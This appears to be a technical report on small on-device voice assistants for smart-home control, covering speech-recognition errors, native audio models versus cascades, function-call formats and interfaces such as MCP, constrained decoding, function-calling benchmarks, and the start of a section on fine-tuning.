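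Average word error rates also combine results from very different recordings. Liquid AI's download page for *LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B*, a small audio model, lists an average of 7.5%, but the model's error rate is 1.95% on LibriSpeech-clean, a set of audiobook readings, and 15.6% on AMI, a set of recorded meetings. A person talking across a kitchen probably sounds more like the meetings than the audiobooks.

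Noise mostly causes speech recognisers to substitute one word for another. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a spoken memory aid for independent living, tested its recogniser on read speech with added noise. The word error rate was 7.2% when the speech was 100 times as powerful as the noise (20 dB) and 10.6% when it was about three times as powerful (5 dB). Substitutions made up about 93% of the errors at both levels. A mild artificial echo was about as damaging as the louder noise, with a word error rate of 10.0%. For device control, substitutions are worse than dropped words. If the recogniser drops "bedroom", the assistant may ask which room the user meant, but it has no reason to ask if the recogniser replaces "bedroom" with "bathroom".

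### Getting device names right

A recogniser does better with unusual names if it has a list of them in advance. Developers call this context biasing. In Mistral's design, the list comes between the audio and the transcript in the recogniser's input, so the model can use it as it writes each word. An assistant could fill this list from the device registry, which is short and rarely changes.

The list partly makes up for the limited knowledge of small models. Mistral found that starting from a larger text model improved recognition of medications, places and well-known people. A larger model does not have this advantage with the names in a private home, so a small recogniser with the right list may recognise them almost as well as a large one.

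Software can also correct the transcript afterwards by replacing "bedroom lamb" with the closest name in the device registry, "bedroom lamp". Neither method helps much when the incorrect name is also registered. If a home has both a bedroom lamp and a bathroom lamp, and "bedroom lamp" is transcribed as "bathroom lamp", the transcript exactly matches the wrong device.

### Speaking the reply

Speech synthesis runs last, and its failures do the least harm because the action has already happened. The delay before speech starts matters more than the total synthesis time, because software can play the first words while it computes the rest. For simple commands such as turning on a lamp, the assistant can skip the spoken reply because the user can see the result.

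Quantisation can make a synthesised voice noticeably less natural. In LFM2.5-Audio, the language model outputs speech as tokens, and a second component turns these into a sound wave. Liquid AI reports that the new version of this component runs eight times as fast as the old one on a phone's main processor. On an automatic score of naturalness, the old version got 3.65 at full precision and 3.11 when stored with 4 bits per parameter. The new version got 3.53 at 4 bits, because its developers simulated the low precision during training.

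Some assistants cover their delay with a stock phrase such as "Let me check on that". In Lin and colleagues' test, Ultravox, an open audio model, opened 88% of its responses this way. It started speaking early, after 3.9 seconds on average, but made its first function call only after 6.0 seconds, later than any other system. Speaking early would be little help to a user waiting for a light to turn on. Ultravox also talked over the user in 48% of its turns.

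### Models that take sound directly

A native audio model takes sound as input without first transcribing it. An encoder converts the sound into a series of vectors, and a small adapter gives these the same form as the vectors for text tokens. The language model processes both together, so a prompt can combine a recorded command with written function definitions, and the model can output the function call itself. Mistral's recogniser has the same three parts but is specialised to output transcripts.

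| Model | Total parameters | Audio encoder | Output | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsone-134M | 134 million | 9 million | Text | Trained for questions about audio |
| LFM2.5-Audio | 1.5 billion | 115 million | Text and speech | English only |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion | About 300 million | Text | 30 seconds of audio |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8.0 billion | About 300 million | Text | 30 seconds of audio |

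LFM2.5-Audio transcribes speech almost as accurately as Whisper large-v3, a widely used recogniser of about the same size with an average word error rate of 7.4%. One model can thus serve as recogniser, language model and synthesiser. The Gemma models output only text, so an assistant that uses them needs a separate synthesiser.

Samsone shows how small such a model can get. Masztalski, Grzeszczyk and Sikorski (2026), in *Samsone*, built three versions at Samsung and ran them on a Galaxy S25 Ultra, using only its main processor. The 134-million-parameter version took 0.76 seconds to process a recording and 0.02 seconds to read the question, and then wrote 87 tokens a second. At that speed a function call of 20 tokens would be ready in about a second:

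0.76 + 0.02 + 20/87 ≈ 1.01 seconds

This is only a calculation, because Masztalski and colleagues did not test function calls. A long device list would also add processing time. Speech is another weak point for Samsone. On MMAU, a test of audio understanding, the 134-million-parameter version answered 73% of questions about everyday sounds correctly but only 48% of those about speech. One possible reason is that Samsone compresses each recording into 50 vectors. Mistral's recogniser would use that many for four seconds of audio, at 12.5 a second.

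Adding audio to a small model may weaken its ability to follow instructions, which is the main reason to use one for device control. Masztalski and colleagues acknowledge that training on audio questions made their model lose general language ability. LFM2.5-Audio scored 28.5% on a spoken version of IFEval, compared with 86.2% for Liquid AI's 1.2-billion-parameter text model on the written version. The tests differ, so the whole gap can't be attributed to audio, but the gap is large. The previous LFM audio model scored 31.2%, so instruction following did not improve in the newer model even though transcription did.

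Further training on one narrow task may recover much of the loss. Liquid AI's *Hear. Understand. Assist. On the road* demonstrates a version of LFM2.5-Audio trained to control eight groups of functions in a simulated car. Given "Close the windows and play some jazz", it produces both actions. A developer who publishes as akashicmarga trained a similar add-on for Home Assistant commands, *LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B-ASR-LoRA-v2*, with 50,000 examples on an Apple computer. Liquid AI has since released newer models, and its *Introducing LFM3* (2026) announced six of around 2 billion parameters in October, including one for audio and one that combines several kinds of input.

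### Cascade or native audio

The usual argument for native audio models is that they respond faster. In Lin and colleagues' test, a cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and an OpenAI synthesiser took 10.1 seconds on average to answer, while five native audio models took between 4.3 and 8.4. All of these systems depend on models far larger than a home hub could run, so the figures don't transfer directly to home hubs. The cascade also waited for each stage to finish before starting the next. A recogniser that transcribes while the user is still talking, like Mistral's real-time version, removes part of that wait.

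A transcript loses the speaker's tone of voice, so "Great, now it's dark" could be read as thanks or a complaint. A cascade can recover some of the tone with an additional model. For example, Arm's developer tutorial *Build a Sentiment-Aware Voice Assistant with On-Device LLMs* adds a classifier that estimates the speaker's mood from the recording. Most device commands can be understood without tone, so this advantage of native audio models matters more in conversation than in switching on lamps.

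The cascade is easier to inspect. If the wrong lamp comes on, the owner can read the transcript and see whether the recogniser or the language model made the mistake. Software can also correct the transcript against the device registry before the language model runs. A native model produces no transcript unless a developer has it write one, which Google DeepMind supports in Gemma 4 with a recommended prompt. Writing the transcript takes extra time, and it may not match whatever the model relied on when it wrote the call.

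A native audio model may handle device names better because it receives the sound and the list of devices together, so it could in principle choose the name that best fits what the person said. In a cascade without context biasing, the speech recognizer transcribes the name without using the list.

### Typed and spoken requests compared

*Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the subject of this report, since it covers cars, homes and wearable devices and includes small language models. The researchers had large language models write about 30,000 requests for 152 functions, then turned the requests into speech with cloned voices and added noise such as wind and engine sounds. The next table shows the percentage of requests for which the same Qwen language models got the functions and all their arguments right when given typed requests and when given transcripts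 from Whisper.

| Model | Direct command, typed | Direct command, spoken | Several actions, typed | Several actions, spoken | Correction, typed | Correction, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | 74.6 | 68.2 | 30.4 | 22.4 | 36.8 | 25.9 |
| Qwen 4B | 80.2 | 72.9 | 34.1 | 26.1 | 41.5 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 8B | 85.6 | 78.1 | 38.7 | 29.4 | 46.8 | 34.5 |

The direct commands, such as "Open the trunk", are short and have no arguments. Speech input lowers scores by 6 to 8 points on these commands and by 11 to 12 on requests in which the speaker corrects a detail. The drop is similar for all three models, which suggests that most of it comes from the transcript and that a somewhat larger language model would not fix it.

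Some of the absolute scores look too low to trust. On commands with one setting, such as "Set the temperature to 72", Qwen 4B got only 6.7% fully right with typed input, far less than on corrections, which seem harder. The scoring may have rejected correct values written in an unexpected form. The comparison between typed and spoken requests is more reliable than the absolute scores.

Larger models' scores drop less when requests are spoken instead of typed. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) converted existing written tests into synthetic speech and kept the original answers, so each spoken request had a typed version. On 313 requests from a test called Confetti, switching from text to speech lowered GPT-Realtime-1.5's score from 64.0% to 59.2%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's from 73.0% to 70.4% and Qwen3-Omni's from 62.2% to 60.4%. Giving each model a transcript from a separate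 recogniser instead of the audio changed its score by at most 1.5 points in either direction, so neither architecture had a clear advantage. Pahwa and colleagues also found that native audio models did not consistently beat cascades.

Laskar and colleagues then examined the requests that a model handled correctly as text but incorrectly as speech. The most common error, in 40% to 57% of cases depending on the model, was choosing the right function but giving it a wrong argument value. In another 26% to 37%, the model made the wrong decision about whether to call a function at all, and better word recognition would probably not fix all of those errors.

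Even a perfect transcript of speech can be harder for a model to handle than written text, because people speak differently from how they write. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) compared written prompts with casual spoken versions of the same content, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The spoken versions were 23% longer, and the share of the model's attention that went to fillers such as "um" rose about sixfold. Adding fillers to clean text lowered accuracy, but removing them from casual speech did not restore it, so filtering them out solves only part of the problem. Ambiguous wording can hurt performance more than the switch from text to speech. Qwen3-Omni lost 24.6 points when Laskar and colleagues rewrote the typed requests to be ambiguous, compared with 1.8 points when the requests were spoken.

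### Accents, noise and other languages

Accents can do more harm than noise. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested hosted voice models from three companies on customer-service tasks for a shop, adding one difficulty at a time. Noise lowered the success rate by 4 points on average, realistic turn-taking by 7 and accents by 10. With accented speech, xAI's model fell from 48% to 30%, while Google's fell only from 45% to 44%. A speech synthesiser produced the accents, so real speakers might fare better or worse. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, a mixed group of speakers with regional British accents had the lowest scores, though further training reduced their disadvantage.

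Laskar and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni stayed fairly stable down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB. Pahwa and colleagues reported significant losses, but they tested down to −5 dB, where the noise is about three times as powerful as the speech. A quiet living room is unlikely to reach that level, but a car with an open window might. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 278 customer-service tasks on which native audio systems completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic audio. According to the benchmark's analysis, many of the additional failures came from what the systems did after hearing the request, not from misheard words.

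Most of these tests use English. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) contains more than 6,000 synthetic spoken requests, including some that need several functions in sequence. It also covers Indic languages, according to the survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026). Google DeepMind reports transcription error rates of 9% for Gemma 4 E2B and 8% for E4B on FLEURS, a multilingual set of recordings. *REMORA* found that sentences mixing Urdu and English caused problems with scripts as well as with recognition. If a recogniser writes "lamp" correctly but in Devanagari letters, a program that looks for the Latin spelling in the device registry won't find it.

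### Corrections and interruptions

A user who says "Turn on the desk lamp, no, the other lamp" names two devices but wants only the second turned on. If the correction comes before the end-of-speech detector fires, both lamps appear in the same request and the language model has to ignore the desk lamp. If it comes later, the model needs the previous function call in its prompt to work out which lamp "other" excludes, and has to decide whether to turn the desk lamp off again. When the user interrupts a spoken reply, software must stop the synthesiser and remove the assistant's voice from the microphone signal before it can recognise the new words.

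Mistral's *Voxtral 3* illustrates the intended behaviour with a scripted phone call. The caller begins a reference number with "4402", apologises and says "4420 1187", and the function call contains only the second version. Systems do this much less reliably with real speakers. In Lin and colleagues' recordings, GPT-Realtime completed 58.8% of the requests that contained a self-correction, and the cascade completed only 17.6%. There were only about 20 such requests, so each one changes a score by 5 or 6 points, but the difference is still large.

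The cascade may have done badly because its detector treated the pause before the correction as the end of the request. Its high rate of interruptions fits that explanation. The transcript could also have lost the stress and timing that mark a correction. This can't explain all of the errors, though, because Qwen 8B got fewer than half of the typed corrections in *Audio2Tool* right.

Some systems call functions before the user has stopped talking. Grok, xAI's voice model, did so in 41.6% of cases and GPT-Realtime in 10.8%. Of the five native audio models, Grok did worst on self-corrections, at 29.4%, and GPT-Realtime did best. Five systems are too few to show that early calls cause the failures. The test simulated the functions, so early calls did no damage. In a house, an early call would turn on the desk lamp or unlock the door before the user said "no". An assistant could prepare the call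 early and hold it until the end-of-speech detector fires, which would keep most of the speed gain without acting on half a sentence.

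## Writing a correct function call

The language model has to turn the user's words into a function call that software can execute. Software can force the call into a valid format, even when the model is very small, but it can't guarantee that the call does what the user asked. Good small models now get most single requests right in standard tests, but they still fail almost every time on long customer-service tasks.

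### The lamp request in full

Developers usually describe functions in JSON Schema, a notation for stating what a piece of JSON may contain. For "dim the living room lamp to 50%", the function definition might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "set_brightness",
  "description": "Set the brightness of one lamp.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "device": {
        "type": "string",
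        "enum": ["living_room_lamp", "bedroom_lamp", "loft_lamp"]
      },
      "level": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 0,
        "maximum": 100,
        "description": "Brightness in percent, e.g. 50"
      }
    },
    "required": ["device", "level"]
  }
}
```

The `enum` line lists the only device names a call may use. The assistant's software can copy these names from the device registry. The `required` line lists the arguments every call must include.

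A chat template, a short piece of code supplied with the model, then merges the standing instructions, the function definitions and the user's words into one prompt. It separates the parts with special tokens that the model learned in training, so using the wrong template can make a good model perform badly. Small changes in wording can matter too. Google's model card for FunctionGemma, in the copy that Unsloth hosts, marks one line of the prompt as essential, the one stating that the model can do function calling with the functions that follow.

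For the lamp, a model that writes its calls in JSON should produce this:

```
{"name": "set_brightness",
 "arguments": {"device": "living_room_lamp", "level": 50}}
```

Not every model uses JSON for its calls. FunctionGemma reads definitions in JSON but writes each call in a format of its own, with the function's name followed by the arguments in braces and special tokens around each piece of text. The developer needs a parser that matches the model's format. The parser turns the text into a function name and two values. Once the software has checked and executed the call, it adds the result to the conversation:

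```
{"device": "living_room_lamp", "level": 50, "status": "ok"}
```

The model runs once more and writes "The living room lamp is at 50%."

This last step can fail even after a correct call. A developer commenting on Liquid AI's announcement of LFM2.5-2.6B said the model once fetched data in the wrong format and then presented the incorrect data as fact. For a simple command, the software can avoid this problem by putting the returned values into a fixed sentence, which also removes the need to run the model again.

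### Interfaces to apps and devices

Function calling requires someone to write the function definitions and a program to carry out the calls. Several interfaces now handle this for apps and devices.

| Interface | What a model can do through it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Call any function that a connected server lists | In wide use, with two releases a year planned |
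| Apple's App Intents | Have Siri run app actions that fit Apple's schemas | Part of Apple's 2026 operating systems |
| Android's AppFunctions | Call functions that apps declare on the phone | Experimental, for selected apps and assistants |
| Home Assistant actions | Control the devices that the owner exposes | In everyday use |
| Matter | Nothing directly, since it carries commands to devices | In everyday use |

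The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to other programs. An MCP server lists its functions. The assistant's software fetches the list, puts the definitions into the prompt and sends the model's calls back to the server. The core of the message for the lamp would be:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "set_brightness",
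            "arguments": {"device": "living_room_lamp", "level": 50}}}
```

The model supplies only the function's name and arguments, and ordinary software writes the rest of the MCP request, so a small model can use MCP without any knowledge of it.

*The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes several changes in the protocol's current version that would help a voice assistant. A server that needs a confirmation or a missing value can now answer a call with "input_required" and a question. The assistant puts the question to the user and sends the call again with the answer, so a door lock could require confirmation before it opens. Each request also carries the function's name in a header, which lets a gateway block a function such as `unlock_door` without reading the whole message. The header doesn't include the arguments, so blocking one particular door takes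 more work. Servers now list their functions in a fixed order and state how long the list stays valid. A model can then reuse its processing of an unchanged prompt, which is useful on slow hardware.

By July, developers were downloading MCP's main software libraries almost half a billion times a month. The project had more than 2,500 contributors when it turned two in November, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a move to two releases a year. This should make it easier for makers of products that change slowly, such as home hubs, to keep up.

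Apple takes a more restrictive approach. *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a developer session from June 2026, explains that any action declared as an App Intent can appear in places such as the Shortcuts app. Siri can run the action from a request in the user's own words only if it also follows one of Apple's predefined schemas, such as the one for sending a message. Siri then works out which contact or document the user means, either from an index of the app's content or by passing the user's words to the app. If a required value is missing, Siri asks for it. Some schemas depend on each other. For example, Apple's development tools won't build an app that can send messages through Siri but can't draft them, because Siri needs the draft when it asks for confirmation.

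This resembles the older design with a fixed set of intents. Apple can test Siri thoroughly on a known catalogue of actions, but an app that does something new has to wait for a suitable schema.

Android's AppFunctions are closer to MCP. In February, Google presented them on the Android Developers Blog (2026) as an on-device counterpart to MCP's cloud servers. According to Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, a developer marks a function in the app's code and describes it in a comment, and a software library turns both into a schema that Android indexes. An assistant with the right permission can search this index and call the function on the phone. Functions can also return specific errors, such as "task not found", which the model can use to correct its call. In principle, a local model could do this without a network connection. For now, only a limited number of apps and assistants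 have full access, and as of May 2026 the connection to Google's assistant Gemini was in a private preview.

Google has also given Gemini other ways to use apps. It offers more than 50 integrations with apps, and in October it let developers in the United States apply the same method to their own apps, as Rao (2026) reported in *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search*. Gemini can also open an app on a virtual screen and tap through it, stopping before checkout so that the user can confirm. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found that this works only for apps on a list that Google controls, and that some listed apps don't work yet. Tapping through screens takes many steps and requires a model that can interpret images, so function calls probably suit small models much better.

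In a home, the call usually passes through two more layers. Home Assistant calls its functions actions (formerly services), and the lamp request becomes the action `light.turn_on` with the lamp's identifier and a brightness of 50%. If the lamp supports Matter, a standard that lets devices from different manufacturers accept the same commands, Home Assistant then sends a command to move to a given level. Matter's brightness scale runs up to 254, so 50% becomes 127. A developer could expose that scale to the model directly, but the model would then have to do arithmetic that ordinary software does reliably.

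### Errors in the order software finds them

Software checks a call in stages, and each stage can catch only certain errors.

| Error | Example for the lamp request | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | JSON that breaks off before the last brace | The parser |
| Wrong function | `turn_off` instead of `set_brightness` | A lookup, but only if the function doesn't exist |
| Missing argument | A device but no level | A check against the definition |
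| Wrong value | `bedroom_lamp`, or a level of 15 | A check against the definition, but only if the value isn't permitted |
| Unrequested extra action | The correct call and another that unlocks the door | Nothing in the definitions |

The errors that software catches most easily also tend to do the least harm. If the output can't be parsed, the lamp doesn't change and the user repeats the command. But an extra call that unlocks the door passes every check in the table, because each call is valid by itself.

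A scoring program that stops at the first error can also misrepresent how a model fails. If a call is unfinished and also names the wrong lamp, the program records only that the call could not be parsed.

### Very small models on fully specified requests

Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, measured these errors in five models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote 100 prompts for five simulated functions, such as fetching the weather or sending an email. Each prompt named the function and gave every value, so the model only had to copy them into JSON. Each model answered every prompt twice, once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and once with sampling, which picks tokens at random but favours the more probable ones. This produced 1,000 outputs.

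Only 5 of them were valid JSON as they stood. Many others contained a usable call with text around it, so Shahriar and Mastoi used a program to extract everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace. The next table shows the percentage of calls that were correct after this extraction.

| Model | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 72 | 32 |
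| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0 | 0 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, only TinyLlama was a chat version, and the test did not use chat templates. A model without instruction tuning continues the text it receives, so it often keeps writing after the call is complete, which probably explains much of the strict result. The 79% is therefore a poor guide to what a current small model can do.

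The models in Shahriar and Mastoi's study mostly failed at the format, not at copying the values. Going by the results for each stage, 732 of the 1,000 outputs failed, and 688 of those contained no JSON that the program could recover. (The paper's text gives lower totals, 588 of 658, which don't match its table, but in both counts about nine in ten failures are of this kind.) Only three failures came from a wrong value. With greedy decoding, every call from Qwen2.5-1.5B that the program could read was fully correct.

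Averages also hid a large difference between functions. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 75%, but it got every calculation, email and to-do request right and failed all 20 weather requests because of formatting. In a home, the owner would notice this kind of failure as one device that never responds to voice commands.

The smaller Qwen model did much worse with sampling than with greedy decoding. Fifty requests succeeded only with greedy decoding and ten only with sampling. The larger model did about equally well with either method. Device commands rarely benefit from variety, so greedy decoding is the safer default, though developers should test it on the functions their assistant will call.

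### Constrained decoding

Software can prevent most format errors by controlling which tokens the model may write. Constrained decoding works as follows.

1. The software converts the function definitions into a grammar, a set of rules that covers every permitted output.
2. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, as it always does.
3. The software sets the probability to zero for any token that could not continue a permitted output.
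4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the call is complete.

If V is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a token t in V is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), summed over all s in V

Suppose the model has just written `"level":` and gives a probability of 0.60 to a quotation mark, which would begin the text "50%". It gives 0.30 to the number 50 and 0.10 to other numbers in the range. The definition requires an integer, so the software rules out the quotation mark. The number 50 now has a probability of 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and greedy decoding picks it. Without the constraint, the model would have written a value of the wrong type.

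The call is then certain to parse, name an existing function and include the required arguments with permitted values, as long as the model finishes it within its output limit and the decoding software supports every rule in the definition. Shahriar and Mastoi, citing Geng and colleagues (2025), note that developers still need to test coverage, output quality and speed. If the model reasons before it answers, the software should apply the grammar only once the call begins, so that it doesn't constrain the reasoning.

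The constraint doesn't ensure that the model picks the right permitted value, and it can hide an error that would otherwise be detected. Suppose a home has a `living_room_lamp` and a `loft_lamp`, and the user says "dim the lounge lamp". Without constraints, a model might write `lounge_lamp`. The lookup would fail, and the assistant could ask which lamp the user meant. With constraints, the model can still write "lo", because `loft_lamp` begins that way, but the software then allows only "ft_lamp". The call passes every check, and the loft lamp dims instead of the living room lamp.

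Similarly, if the user names a device that the home doesn't have and the grammar permits only function calls, the model has to pick some other device, which results in over-actuation. The grammar therefore needs to allow an answer without a call, such as a question to the user.

### The Berkeley leaderboard

Current models write valid calls much more often than those that Shahriar and Mastoi tested, so newer benchmarks focus on whether the call is correct. Most published scores come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025) describes its scoring method, which parses each call into a syntax tree, with the function's name at the top and the arguments below, and compares it with the accepted answers. The order of the arguments doesn't matter, and the method works for thousands of functions because it doesn't have to execute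 them.

The single-turn part of BFCL has four main categories:

- **Simple:** the prompt offers one function, and the request needs one call.
- **Multiple:** the prompt offers several functions, and the model has to choose one.
- **Parallel:** the request needs several calls to the same function, as in "dim the living room and bedroom lamps".
- **Parallel multiple:** the request needs several calls, and the model has to choose the functions.

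Each category also has a "live" version with functions and requests contributed by users. In another category, irrelevance, none of the functions provided fit the request, so the correct response is to call none of them.

FunctionGemma, a very small model, does much worse as requests get more complex. It scores 61.6% on simple requests and 29.5% on parallel multiple ones. On the live versions, it scores 36.2% and 20.8%. Its irrelevance score is 73.7%, so it called a function in about a quarter of the cases where none was suitable. These errors may matter most for a voice assistant, since each one could operate a device that nobody mentioned.

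The leaderboard has changed a lot since it began. The second version added the live data and the third added conversations of several turns, according to PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the download page for its software. The fourth added web search, memory and sensitivity to format. In that version, long tasks dominate the overall score. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation for a separate testing program, gives the weights as 40% for tasks with search and memory, 30% for conversations of several turns, and 10% each for live requests, non-live requests and irrelevance. Its sample run of Alibaba's model qwen-plus had only ten requests per category, but it illustrates the effect of the weights:

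0.4 × 35.8 + 0.3 × 37.5 + 0.1 × (85 + 85 + 95) = 52.1

A model that got 85% of single-turn requests right therefore scored 52 overall. For choosing a model to operate lamps, the scores for individual categories are more useful, because 70% of the overall score comes from tasks that bear little resemblance to voice commands.

### Native format or plain instructions

Many models have a native format for function calling, with special tokens for function definitions and calls. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models do better if a developer ignores that format and gives ordinary instructions. Their prompt lists the functions and asks for a JSON list of calls, or an empty list if no function fits. They used a dedicated small model to write the calls and another model to talk with the user.

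The next table shows their results on BFCL's non-live requests for Qwen-3 4B with reasoning switched on. "Standard prompt" means plain instructions like those BFCL uses for models without a native format.

| Category | Taheri and colleagues' prompt | Standard prompt | Native format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 96.0 | 76.1 | 75.3 |
| Multiple | 97.5 | 97.0 | 96.5 |
| Parallel | 92.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
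| Parallel multiple | 90.5 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Average | 94.1 | 88.7 | 88.6 |

The table doesn't really support Taheri and colleagues' conclusion that models call functions more accurately when they follow plain instructions. The standard prompt also consists of plain instructions, and it did no better than the native format. Nearly all of the new prompt's 5.5-point gain comes from the simple category, where something specific to that prompt must have helped.

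One likely cause is a hint to the model to write values in the same format as the examples in the function definition, such as "Paris, France" instead of "Paris". Taheri and colleagues added this hint after repeated tests on BFCL itself. The simple category also includes Java and JavaScript functions, which are harder than Python ones. In EvalScope's sample run, qwen-plus got all ten Python requests right but only five of the Java and six of the JavaScript ones. A different mix of languages could shift this score considerably.

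The same problem weakens the comparison with large models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two hosted models from 2025, scored about 73% on simple requests, compared with 96.0% for Qwen-3 4B, but they used their native formats and were tested without the hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Qwen-3 4B by 1.5 to 2 points on both kinds of parallel request.

In several tests, Taheri and colleagues' prompt did not win at all:

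- Qwen-3 1.7B averaged 72.8% on live requests with their prompt, 73.6% with the standard prompt and 74.6% with its native format.
- Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini averaged 44.3% on live requests with their prompt, which beat its native format (30.0%) but fell far short of the standard prompt (62.5%).
- Gemma-3 1B, which has no native format, got 21.8% of the simple non-live requests right with their prompt and 43.5% with the standard one. On parallel requests the order reversed, with 22.0% against 2.0%.

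The live averages should also be read with care, because they give equal weight to categories of very different sizes. The live parallel category has only 16 requests, and the parallel multiple category has 24. For Qwen-3 4B, the new prompt raised the live average by 5.2 points over the native format, but the gains in the two larger categories were smaller, at 2.7 points for simple requests and 1.6 for multiple ones.

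Small models are evidently sensitive to the prompt, but no single format suits them all, so a developer should test both the native format and plain instructions on the functions that the assistant will use. An example value in each definition, such as the "e.g. 50" in the lamp's, adds a few tokens and may help with either format.

Reasoning made a larger and more consistent difference than the format. On live simple requests, letting the model reason before the call raised Qwen-3 0.6B from 50.0% to 66.2% and Qwen-3 4B from 78.6% to 90.3%. But reasoning also makes the user wait longer, which is a drawback for requests such as turning on a light.

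### Do instruction scores predict function calling?

A function call is an instruction with a strict format, so a model that follows instructions well should also write good calls. Liquid AI published scores on both abilities for the six models compared earlier, which have 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | BFCL v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-1b | 79.6 | 21.0 | 52.4 |
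| Granite-4.0-h-1b | 80.1 | 24.9 | 50.7 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 86.2 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.7 | 21.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.4 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.3 | 20.5 | 16.6 |

Granite-4.0-1b beats LFM2.5-1.2B by three points on BFCL, although its IFBench score is less than half of LFM2.5-1.2B's. Gemma 3 1B has almost the same IFBench score as Granite-4.0-1b but does far worse on function calls. Across the six models, the correlation between IFBench and BFCL scores is only 0.45, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation.

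IFEval, the older and easier test, correlates more closely with function-calling scores, at 0.89. This would make sense if function calling in models of this size depends mainly on practice with familiar formats, which helps on IFEval but much less on IFBench. But six models are too few to be sure, and IFEval doesn't put the top three in the right order either.

The results differ for the five larger models, of 2.6 to 9.7 billion parameters, in Liquid AI's announcement of LFM2.5-2.6B. Their scores on the fourth version of BFCL range from 37.0 for Gemma 4 E2B to 60.1 for Qwen3.5-9B. IFBench ranks these models almost exactly as BFCL does, with a correlation of 0.96. Their scores on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval's constraints to conversations, have almost no correlation with their BFCL scores (−0.09).

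The two comparisons use different versions of BFCL, and the second gives most of its weight to long tasks with many instructions that the model hasn't seen before. That could explain why IFBench scores predict results on one version and not the other. But four of the five larger models come from two families, Gemma and Qwen, so the close match may reflect how Google and Alibaba train their models. At best, a low instruction-following score is a reason to avoid a model. The scores don't show which of two good models would write better function calls, and testing both on the assistant's own functions takes little effort.

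### Tasks with many calls

Some requests need calls that the user never mentions. ToolSandbox, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues (2025), simulates a phone whose state changes with each call. To send a message while the mobile connection is off, for example, the model first has to turn the connection on. Other requests lack a necessary detail, and the model has to notice that it is missing instead of making it up. LFM2.5-2.6B scores 77.8 on ToolSandbox, Qwen3.5-9B 76.4 and Gemma 4 E2B 52.4, so the better small models handle short chains of dependent calls fairly well.

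They perform poorly on the banking tasks in τ³-Bench. This benchmark is part of a series that began with τ-bench, in which a model talks to a simulated customer and calls functions while following the company's rules.

| Model | ToolSandbox | τ³-Bench Banking |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 77.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.0 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 52.4 | 3.4 |

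All five models score below 6, and the largest comes third. The differences are too small to be a basis for choosing between them. A larger model within this range does not solve the problem either, since Qwen3.5-9B has twice the parameters of Qwen3.5-4B and does no better.

Most household commands are much more like the tasks in ToolSandbox than like a bank's customer service. But if an assistant also handles bookings, refunds or insurance claims, a developer can use a larger model for those services, or have ordinary software lead the user through a fixed sequence of steps while the small model fills in one value at a time.

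## Training a small model for instructions and function calls

A small model that almost never writes a usable function call can learn to get most calls right from ten thousand or more worked examples. It learns the format, the functions and the usual ways people ask for them. However, it may still fail on a new function or in another language, and it may become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

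### Four kinds of training

Developers can follow pretraining with four kinds of training, and they often combine several.

| Kind of training | Data | Signal | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests with correct outputs | The probability of each correct token | The right format, and stopping in time |
| Distillation | Requests and a larger model | The gap between the two models' probabilities | Better choices where several answers are plausible |
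| Preference training | Pairs of a better and a worse output | How far the better output gains on the worse one | Fewer plausible but unwanted outputs |
| Reinforcement learning with a checking program | Requests and the program | A score for the model's own output | Practice at completing whole tasks |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task it will do. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the output the developer wants. Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* lists four parts for each example: the available functions, a system prompt with context such as the date, the user's request and the expected calls. A shortened example for the lamp request might look like this:

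```
{"functions": ["set_brightness"],
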